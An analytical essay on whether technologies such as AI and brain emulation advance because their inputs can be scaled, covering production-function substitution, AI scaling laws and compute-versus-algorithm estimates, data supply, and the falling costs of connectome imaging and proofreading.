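K and L are the amounts of two inputs, such as computing power and researchers, Y is what they produce together, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

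A numerical case makes the differences plain. Hold K at 1, give both inputs equal weight, and raise L from 1 to 100:

| ρ | σ | Output when L = 100 | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 50.5 | no limit |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| towards −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the inputs are perfect substitutes and the formula is a weighted sum. The bottom row shows a pure bottleneck, the limiting case in which the formula becomes the minimum of K and L and the hundredfold increase has no effect. A technology that depends on its inputs in this way arrives when the last of them reaches the required amount, however fast the others grow.

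Everyday experience lies between these extremes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Nobody has yet measured σ convincingly for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got two opposite answers. When they measured computing power directly, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. As chips became cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought much more compute per employee. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster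 than wages, and on this measure σ was indistinguishable from zero. The data are also poor, since Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) assumes the middle case, ρ = 0, in which progress depends on computers multiplied by people.

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If these figures held for AI research, unlimited researchers with a fixed supply of compute could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 100. The note gives good reasons to distrust this calculation. The estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula over thousandfold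 or millionfold increases. Economists also tend to find more substitution over long periods than short ones, possibly because people need time to invent ways of working that suit whatever has become plentiful.

Historical evidence suggests that this reorganisation matters a great deal. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), an accounting of American productivity growth, finds that machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers did at the same kinds of task. But most of the gain came from handing over more tasks to machines. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, the paper estimates, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that occurred between then and 2023.

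Researchers can remove a technology's bottleneck by discovering how to do with a scalable input what they used to do with a scarce one. A forecaster who ranks a field's current inputs by how well they scale will miss such a discovery, which may be the most important event in the field's history.

### Needing several things at once

A technology with several requirements is likely to arrive later than we would expect from any one of them alone. Suppose it has three independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of being ready by 2050. The chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For the technology to have a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, each requirement would need about a 79% chance of being ready by then.

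Sandberg's simulation treats brain emulation this way, with emulation arriving once hardware, scanning and neuroscience have all arrived. In 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064, counting only the runs in which emulation arrived. Hardware came last in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But when Sandberg replaced the historical data on computing power with an older series and left the neuroscience assumptions unchanged, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51%, and hardware fell to 32%. Sandberg acknowledged that many of the numbers were guesses. The shift in the most common bottleneck is discouraging for a forecasting rule that depends on knowing which input will come last.

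Real requirements are rarely independent. The same funding may pay for better microscopes and more neuroscience, and progress in one often helps the other. If the three requirements always succeeded or failed together, the chance of having all of them would be 50%, not 12.5%. People who forget this can multiply a long list of probabilities and get a tiny number for almost anything. Each probability should be the chance of meeting that requirement *given* that the earlier ones have been met.

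A forecast should also count the alternative routes to a technology. If any one of three independent approaches would be enough, and each is 50% likely to work by 2050, the chance of success is 87.5%. Forethought's note on compute calls this a "strongest link" case, as opposed to a "weakest link" case in which every part is needed, and argues that a good deal of AI research is of the "strongest link" kind. Developers who can't afford large experiments might learn enough from small ones, design better experiments, or improve the software around a model.

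### Counting inputs instead of years

If an input grows exponentially, a later period contains much more of it than an earlier period of the same length. Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, used this to argue against the 372-year wait for human-level AI extrapolated from Hanson's survey of experts.

Xu and Shulman compared progress in AI to saving money. One dollar that grows by 10% a year takes about 217 years to become $1 billion, and then only 24 more to become $10 billion. At $1 billion, the account is already 90% of the way to $10 billion on a logarithmic scale. Somebody who instead assumes that a tenth of the money means a tenth of the time will expect reaching $10 billion to take more than 2,100 years in total.

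Xu and Shulman then worked out what 372 more years of business as usual would mean for AI. If the world economy grew at 3.5% a year and spending on the largest training run grew with it, that spending would rise by a factor of about 10⁵. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and at that rate each dollar would buy 10⁴⁸ times more computing power after 372 years. Together, these give about 10⁵³ times more compute. Starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took roughly 10²³ operations to train, the largest training run would reach 10⁷⁶ operations. Xu and Shulman acknowledged that this exceeds physical limits. It is also vastly more than the computation evolution needed to produce human brains, so they concluded that AI could not require so much and that the extrapolation must be wrong.

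Their alternative was that experts' sense of progress lags behind the inputs and catches up near the end. A human's brain is less than ten times the size of a chimpanzee's, and more than 99% of evolutionary time had passed before chimpanzees appeared. Yet most people would probably say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was much less than 90% of the way to human level. The larger 2016 survey fits this idea reasonably well. According to AI Impacts, 67% of its respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating. Those with less than ten years in their area, who had seen only the recent progress, gave answers that implied a wait of 24 years, much shorter than the wait implied by the veterans' answers.

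In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated AI research as a series of attempts to build AGI that had all failed up to the end of 2020, and used three ways of counting attempts to calculate the chance that one would succeed by 2036. Counting by calendar year gave 4% in the central case, counting by the work researchers had done gave 8%, and counting by growth in compute gave 15%. All three calculations used the same record of failure. The last two figures are higher because Davidson expected the number of researchers and the amount of compute to increase quickly, which meant more attempts in the same sixteen years.

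The obvious objection to Xu and Shulman is that compute might not be the bottleneck. Hanson's figure was a number of years, so he did not have to believe that AI needs 10⁵³ times more compute. If researchers lacked the right ideas, they could wait 372 years for them while computing power went unused, and the amount of unused compute would not show how much AI needs. Xu and Shulman's argument therefore requires that compute can substitute for insight to a considerable degree in the production function. The comparison with evolution gives this some support, since evolution produced intelligence by brute search without insight, but it doesn't show how to set up such a search on a computer.

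Hanson could not easily press the objection, because he had suggested elsewhere that better hardware is a main cause of better algorithms. He thought there might always be plenty of decent ideas, most of which researchers cannot explore until they have faster machines. If that is right, compute also limits the supply of ideas, and counting years makes little sense.

The objection might be decisive for another technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing. Chemists use computers to design molecules, but computing was not the input in short supply, so a forecaster who counted doublings of computing power would have learned little about when the technology would arrive.

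## Did AI advance because its inputs could be scaled?

A forecaster could have learned a good deal about AI progress by counting doublings of computing power. Since about 2012, developers have usually given each generation of record-setting systems far more computation than the last. It is harder to show that the added computation caused the progress, because methods and data improved during the same years. At least one senior researcher with access to a leading company's internal figures now attributes most of the progress to better methods.

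### Where the inputs came from

A computer drawing a video game does the same arithmetic for millions of pixels at once, so graphics chips contain many small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split among those units just as well. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current boom. Factories already making these chips for gamers could also supply AI researchers.

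Text was available on similar terms, because people had put it on the internet for their own reasons and copying it cost almost nothing. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes a collection of the kind OpenAI used for its 2019 model GPT-2. It held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The links and votes served as a free quality filter, though the users hadn't intended them that way.

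Developers can also spread one training run over thousands of processors. In the simplest arrangement, every processor holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. Each calculates how the model's values should change, the processors average the results, and every copy makes the same change before the next step begins. Because the steps must run one after another, extra processors can't eliminate all of the training time, and beyond a certain batch size they save little. For language, even this much parallel work depended on the invention of the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and which processes all the words of a training passage at once. The LSTM, the leading design until then, processes a passage one word at a time.

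Finally, AI researchers find out quickly whether an idea works. A program can score a language model on how well it predicts unfamiliar text without a human judge, and a small trial takes hours or days. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested years of improvements on models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable values in a network). The largest commercial models have thousands of times more. Many small trials can run at once, so extra chips allow more experiments as well as bigger models.

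### Scaling laws

In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build in human knowledge of a task, only to be outperformed by general methods that improved as computation became cheaper. Sutton supported this with selected examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but no measurements. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, provided measurements for language.

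They found that a model's *loss* falls along a predictable curve as developers increase its size, its training text or its compute. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. For compute, researchers now usually write the curve as

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

where C is training compute, C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody's writing is entirely predictable. The 2020 paper used the same power law without L∞, which later researchers added because it fitted better, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024).

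The exponent α is small. Gundlach and colleagues quote a value of 0.154 from the best-known later study. With that value, ten times the compute reduces the removable part of the loss to about 70% of its previous value (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70), and halving it takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)). Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments, which used different text, gave an exponent of 0.093, which means halving takes about 1,700 times the compute.

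With returns like these, progress would be slow if compute grew slowly. Chip performance per dollar has lately improved by 49% a year, so a developer with a fixed budget would wait 11 years for a 90-fold increase in compute. Leading developers have increased training compute about fivefold a year, a rate that gives the same increase in 2.8 years. This supports the claim about inputs fairly strongly, because few inputs in any field can grow 90-fold in three years.

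The curve also made spending easier to justify. A company could train a series of small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying for it. But it could not use the curve to predict what the larger model would be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A curve is also not guaranteed to continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because the slope can differ between ranges.

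Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put extra compute mainly into larger models, with only modest increases in text. That advice was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one penalty against the other. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the earlier study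 erred partly because its models were too small and it did not count some of their parameters.

Developers have since moved away from this recipe too. Smaller models cost less to run, so companies train them on much more text than the formula recommends, up to a hundred times as much by Patel and Han's estimate. Developers have also added a second stage of training that neither formula covers.

### The growth of compute and its cost

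Epoch AI keeps a running account of the main inputs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave these figures in November 2026:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
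| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

The last two rows multiply to 5.2, close to the growth in training compute. The periods do not match exactly, but on a logarithmic scale roughly three-quarters of the growth came from spending more and a quarter from better chips.

Each unit of compute costs less than it did, but the total bill is vast. What has mattered is that a company with money can quickly get much more compute. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. In *AI*, a commentary on Anthropic's draft share prospectus, Parekh (2026) adds up commitments that could bring the company's computing bill to $750 billion in the coming years.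 Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

The money buys physical things such as data centres and the chips that fill them. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre, which draws as much power as about a million American homes, takes around two years to build. The largest one it knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Two years is slow compared with software development, but a company can build several data centres at once, and filling them with chips requires no new inventions.

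Training compute can't keep growing twice as fast as chip sales forever. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used under half. A company that started with an eighth of the total and doubled its share every year would have all of it in three years. After that, its training compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry, except by switching chips from serving customers to training. Finance is probably a more distant limit. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concludes from Anthropic's building programme that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

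### The case for methods

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. These figures fit badly with the view that AI advanced because compute scaled, since the best models should then have needed much more compute each year.

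Epoch AI says that training compute for leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Starting from the roughly 10²³ operations that OpenAI used for GPT-3, that would mean about 10²⁷ today, at least ten times Kaplan's figure. In a note quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had also told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. These figures suggest that Anthropic's training runs grew more slowly than the industry trend. They don't prove that the runs stopped growing, because two models can both be under 10²⁶ operations and still differ greatly.

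It is slightly uncertain how widely Kaplan's statement applies. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure covers both the first and second stages of training. But Vladimir Nesov points out there that "most" models may exclude the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable.

Better methods also account for a large share of AI's progress in outside estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. Their statistical model assigns each AI model one number for its capability and each test one number for its difficulty, and predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about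 six each year.

Sixfold growth a year from methods, multiplied by fivefold growth from compute, gives thirtyfold growth in *effective compute*, the amount of compute the old methods would have needed for the same results. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for slightly more than half of that growth. Their share would be about 40% under an older estimate, which put the gain from methods at 2.8-fold a year for language models between 2012 and 2023. These estimates count better data as part of "methods".

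Some of the clearest cases come from the second stage of training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text. In the second, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and developers reward success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's numbers. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Both comparisons are within one company, which matters because the two companies measured loss on different text.

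OpenAI's series shows the same thing over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the improvement in those years must have come from outside pretraining. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, although the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement.

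### Do better methods depend on compute?

Defenders of the claim about inputs can fairly reply that many improvements in method help little without a great deal of compute. The evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who removed the improvements in a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute each weakened version needed to reach the same loss. Together, all the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they did not test kept the total factor under 100. Yet an earlier study of published language models had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

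Accounting for scale removes most of the discrepancy. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly poor loss to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. Hoffmann's correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale, but almost none in small models. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

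This also shows how easily growth in compute can be mistaken for progress in methods. If a company adopts a modern Transformer and then changes only the amount of compute, its methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

The result depends on a long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million parameters to ones thousands of times larger, and it covers only the period up to 2023, which leaves out reasoning models. Still, it is consistent with how the Transformer works, since the Transformer removed the LSTM's need to read in sequence. Much of the later work went into keeping large training runs from running out of memory or becoming unstable. Patel and Han argue that the main value of this later work was to make more compute usable.

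Patel and Han also found gains that needed no extra compute. They trained small models with every combination of the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per model. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 44, or about 1.9-fold a year. Anyone with a modest budget could have made these gains, but they were much smaller than the growth in compute over the same period.

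*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post whose writer disclaims any expertise, discusses a similar case. The program nanochat matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, while OpenAI spent about $43,000. The post suggests dividing this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips. The split is a guess, but most of the saving has to come from something other than hardware prices.

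The reply is weaker for recent progress. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that companies probably compare this year's methods with last year's, not with those of 2012. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times better. If the company tested both sets of methods at the 2025 scale instead, the gain might be 2.5 times. Growing compute inflated the estimate, but most of the gain was real. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure, but the reasoning seems right, because one year of growth in compute can't exaggerate an algorithm's value nearly as much as a decade of growth can.

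The second part of the reply is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use compute even if the final training run is small. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. Much of the rest went to serving paying customers, but a large amount was available for experiments. Kaplan credits algorithms but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

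Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labour, four times the research compute makes progress 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli's main conclusion does not depend on them. That conclusion concerns a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models have lately been improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips, and that allowing for those chips reduces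 AI's share to under half. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The reply largely succeeds for the period up to 2023, because the two biggest improvements in method were valuable only while compute was growing. A field with a fixed budget would have gained little from either. The reply is only partly successful for the years since. Larger training runs do not explain Anthropic's recent progress, so the reply has to rely on the compute used for experiments, and nobody has published how much was used or what effect it had. This leaves the explanation that AI developers could multiply both the compute that went into their models and the number of ideas they tested, while still needing skilled researchers throughout.

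The reply also risks making the claim unfalsifiable if it counts every better algorithm as a product of compute. A developer that reached the frontier through its own research, using little compute *in total*, would be evidence against the claim. Anthropic is not an example, because it spends at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

### The supply of data

Developers could easily scale up text while they had used only a little of it. Under Hoffmann's rule, the text a model needs grows as the square root of its compute, so a 10,000-fold increase in compute requires 100 times as much text. Developers found that text by moving from selected web pages to copies of nearly the whole public internet. They cannot repeat that increase the same way, because people add new writing far more slowly than companies add chips.

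Selecting better text helps up to a point. By 2025 the makers of public text collections were training programs to recognise which pages would most improve a model. But strict selection leaves less text, and a developer who repeats it dozens of times gets worse results than one who uses a larger, lower-quality collection once. Developers also use up the supply faster when they train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

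Reinforcement learning lets developers partly substitute compute for text, the scarce input in the production function. A developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as writing software that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Both the attempts and the marking run on chips, so this source of training data grows with the supply of compute.

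On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning as an advance as large as the Transformer on some tests. It also notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the second stage of training, using a smaller model. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, as did Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that both companies may have sped up because they began using large-scale reinforcement learning.

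Developers also train models on *synthetic data*, text that other models have written. This clearly works for small models, which can learn from the output of larger ones. It is less certain that synthetic data can keep improving the largest models. Patel and Han did not test this but consider it a crucial open question, because pretraining would lose its main source of progress if the gains proved limited.

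Neither method removes the need for people. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on material from human experts, whose hours are about as hard to increase as those of the scientists in Goolsbee's study. Automatic marking also works best where a correct answer is easy to recognise. A program can check a proof or test software in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy was sound. There is also no store of recorded movement for training robots that is comparable to the text on the web.

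## What has held back brain emulation?

Nobody had built up a free store of brain data, as people had with text on the web. Researchers who want to emulate a brain have to produce almost all of their data in the laboratory. The work has six stages, and extra money helps some of them far more than others:

| Stage | What the work involves | What extra money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | Measuring the firing of neurons in a living animal | Better instruments, but light reaches only the outer layers of a large brain |
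| Preserving | Fixing the brain's structure with chemicals | More tissue treated at once, but no faster reaction |
| Slicing or expanding | Cutting the tissue very thin, or swelling it in a gel | More pieces handled side by side, each taking as long as before |
| Imaging | Photographing the tissue under microscopes | More microscopes, and a proportionally faster scan |
| Tracing | Following each neuron from image to image and correcting mistakes | Computing power, along with people to check the results |
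| Fitting and running a model | Setting the model's values to match the data | Computing power, which helps only if the data exist |

Recording comes first because the animal has to be alive for it, and mapping destroys the brain.

### Preserving and imaging the tissue

To preserve a brain, researchers pump fixing chemicals through it as the animal dies, then remove it and cut it into slabs. The chemicals need time to soak through the tissue, and nobody can speed this up. But a laboratory can treat many slabs at once and the whole stage takes weeks, so by Amdahl's law this serial step hardly slows a project that lasts for decades. Damage to the tissue is a bigger worry. Slabs about a millimetre thick reliably give good results, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that larger brains are harder to cut cleanly, and that torn or missing tissue makes neurons harder to follow from one section to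 the next.

Imaging speed depends on the number of microscopes. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. In short bursts, such a machine can record 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, but downtime and sample changes reduce the realistic rate to 100 to 200 million. At 200 million, imaging a mouse brain in voxels 10 nanometres across would take about 80 microscope-years, or four years with twenty machines.

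A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so the same method would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. Using voxels 20 nanometres across, which Zanichelli and colleagues elsewhere treat as fine enough for tracing connections, would reduce the total to about 24,000 microscope-years, because each voxel would have eight times the volume. This is fairly close to the figure of 16,000 microscopes for a one-year scan in the 2026 essay on emulation and the AI transition.

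An advanced instrument of this general kind costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up, so 24,000 of them would cost between $12 billion and $240 billion. Imaging meets half of the definition of a scalable input, because the work divides cleanly among machines. It falls short on the other half, because the supply of fast machines would be hard to multiply quickly. Only a handful of facilities in the world own several, and many biologists have no access to even one. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images of a fly's brain, now leads a project to image samples for researchers without access.

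### Tracing becomes computation

In the 1970s, the team mapping the worm *C. elegans* tried to trace its neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory. It was not powerful enough, so they printed the microscope images and followed each neuron through them with coloured pens. The project took 15 years and produced the first connectome, published in 1986.

Tracing is difficult because small errors accumulate. A nerve fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth, and one mistake can join it to the wrong neuron. A program can make no more than about one mistake per 72,000 images if it is to have an even chance of following the whole fibre correctly. Until recently no program came near this, so people had to check and correct the results, which is called proofreading.

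Mapping a fruit fly neuron nevertheless takes far less human work than it once did. In a 2018 trial, researchers spent an average of 11.2 hours per neuron on 120 neurons. A 2020 map of about half of a fly's central brain took 50 to 100 person-years for some 22,000 neurons, or roughly four to eight hours each (at 1,800 working hours a year). The FlyWire project's complete map of a female fly's brain, published in 2024, covered 139,255 neurons and took 33 person-years of proofreading, or less than half an hour per neuron.

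From 2018 to 2024, the amount done per hour of human work grew about 1.7-fold each year, mainly because software took over the first pass and left people to correct it. Other stages improved more slowly. The number of beams in the fastest electron microscopes rose from 61 in 2015 to 91 in 2019, and the amount of data that researchers can record from living neurons has grown by about 30% a year since 2008. The stage that researchers could hand over to computers therefore improved fastest. These measures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to count in favour of the claim about inputs.

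The latest fly map is a reason for caution, because it gives no sign that the labour needed to proofread each neuron was still falling. The map of the male fly's 166,700 neurons, published in September 2026, took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). That is slightly more per neuron than the female map took, although the male map also includes the nerve cord, so the two are not directly comparable.

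### The price of a mouse connectome

The male fly's connectome is still the largest of any whole brain, and a mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 400 times as many as the fly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, it put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and proofreading, in which people check the work of software, at a further $7 billion to $21 billion. Proofreading would therefore account for more than 95% of the cost. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

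Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million. Much of the difference comes from PATHFINDER, a program Google Research released in 2025. It learned what real neurons look like from thousands of examples that people had checked, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives $90 million to $260 million, so PATHFINDER could account for nearly all of the fall in proofreading costs. It can't account for the whole fall to $100 million, because imaging alone was expected to cost at least twice that.

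The $100 million is a forecast, and Schons also gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions for a first mouse map, with later ones costing tens of millions. The starting point is uncertain too. Wellcome's estimate works out at $100 to $300 of proofreading per neuron, but Schons elsewhere puts it at about $1,000 for rodents, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. The largest piece of mouse brain imaged and traced by 2025 was one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. By January of that year, people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals. A team led by the Allen Institute plans to image ten cubic millimetres next, or 2% to 3% of the brain, using two 91-beam microscopes over five years.

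Mapping the human brain is much further off. The full cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals, a 165-fold reduction in nearly forty years. To map a human brain for around a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the cost per neuron another 10,000-fold, to one cent. At the average rate since 1986, that would take about 70 more years, though costs have recently been falling much faster.

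### Chemistry that saves microscopes

Researchers have also cut costs with a discovery in the wet lab. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, which is too coarse for tracing fine nerve fibres. In 2015 researchers reported *expansion microscopy*, which gets round this limit by enlarging the tissue instead of improving the microscope. They soak it in a chemical that forms a gel, loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells and moves the molecules apart evenly in every direction.

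The effective resolution is the microscope's resolution divided by the expansion factor. If the tissue becomes 16 times longer in each direction, a microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can effectively resolve about 16. A 2025 method called LICONN achieved about 20 nanometres in practice. The tissue's volume grows 4,096-fold (16³), so an expanded mouse brain would fill about two litres and a human brain nearly five cubic metres.

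LICONN used a standard light microscope, which imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that speed, a whole mouse brain would take around 370 microscope-years, compared with 80 for the fastest electron microscopes. But a laboratory can buy ordinary light microscopes far more easily than 91-beam electron microscopes. The gel also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which helps them identify types of connection. This information is mostly missing from the grey images that electron microscopes produce.

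*Protein barcodes* address the tracing problem chemically. The non-profit E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins into a living mouse's brain. Each neuron makes its own combination, so after staining, a program can match two fragments of the same cell even if the tissue between them is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than with a single colour.

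E11 Bio has labelled neurons with protein barcodes in about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of tissue, one part in 50,000 of a mouse brain. If each protein is either present or absent, 18 of them give 262,144 combinations, so about 270 of a mouse's neurons would share each barcode, and the software would also have to use their positions to tell them apart. Delivering the genes for these proteins is a harder problem, because the best viruses that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reach only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. For a human brain, researchers would have to deliver the genes while the person was alive.

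These methods are some evidence against the view that computation scales and laboratory work doesn't. Expansion microscopy replaced scarce electron microscopes with common light microscopes, and barcodes may replace much of the human checking. However, the improvement came from an invention, so a funder could not have gotten more of it simply by spending more. A forecaster in 2014 who counted electron microscopes would have missed expansion microscopy.

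### Recording from living neurons

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to its inputs. To learn this, researchers have to record the activity of living neurons, usually by giving an animal a gene for a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Microscopes can take years to image preserved tissue, but recordings from a living animal have to be made in less time, and the animal's movement makes them harder.

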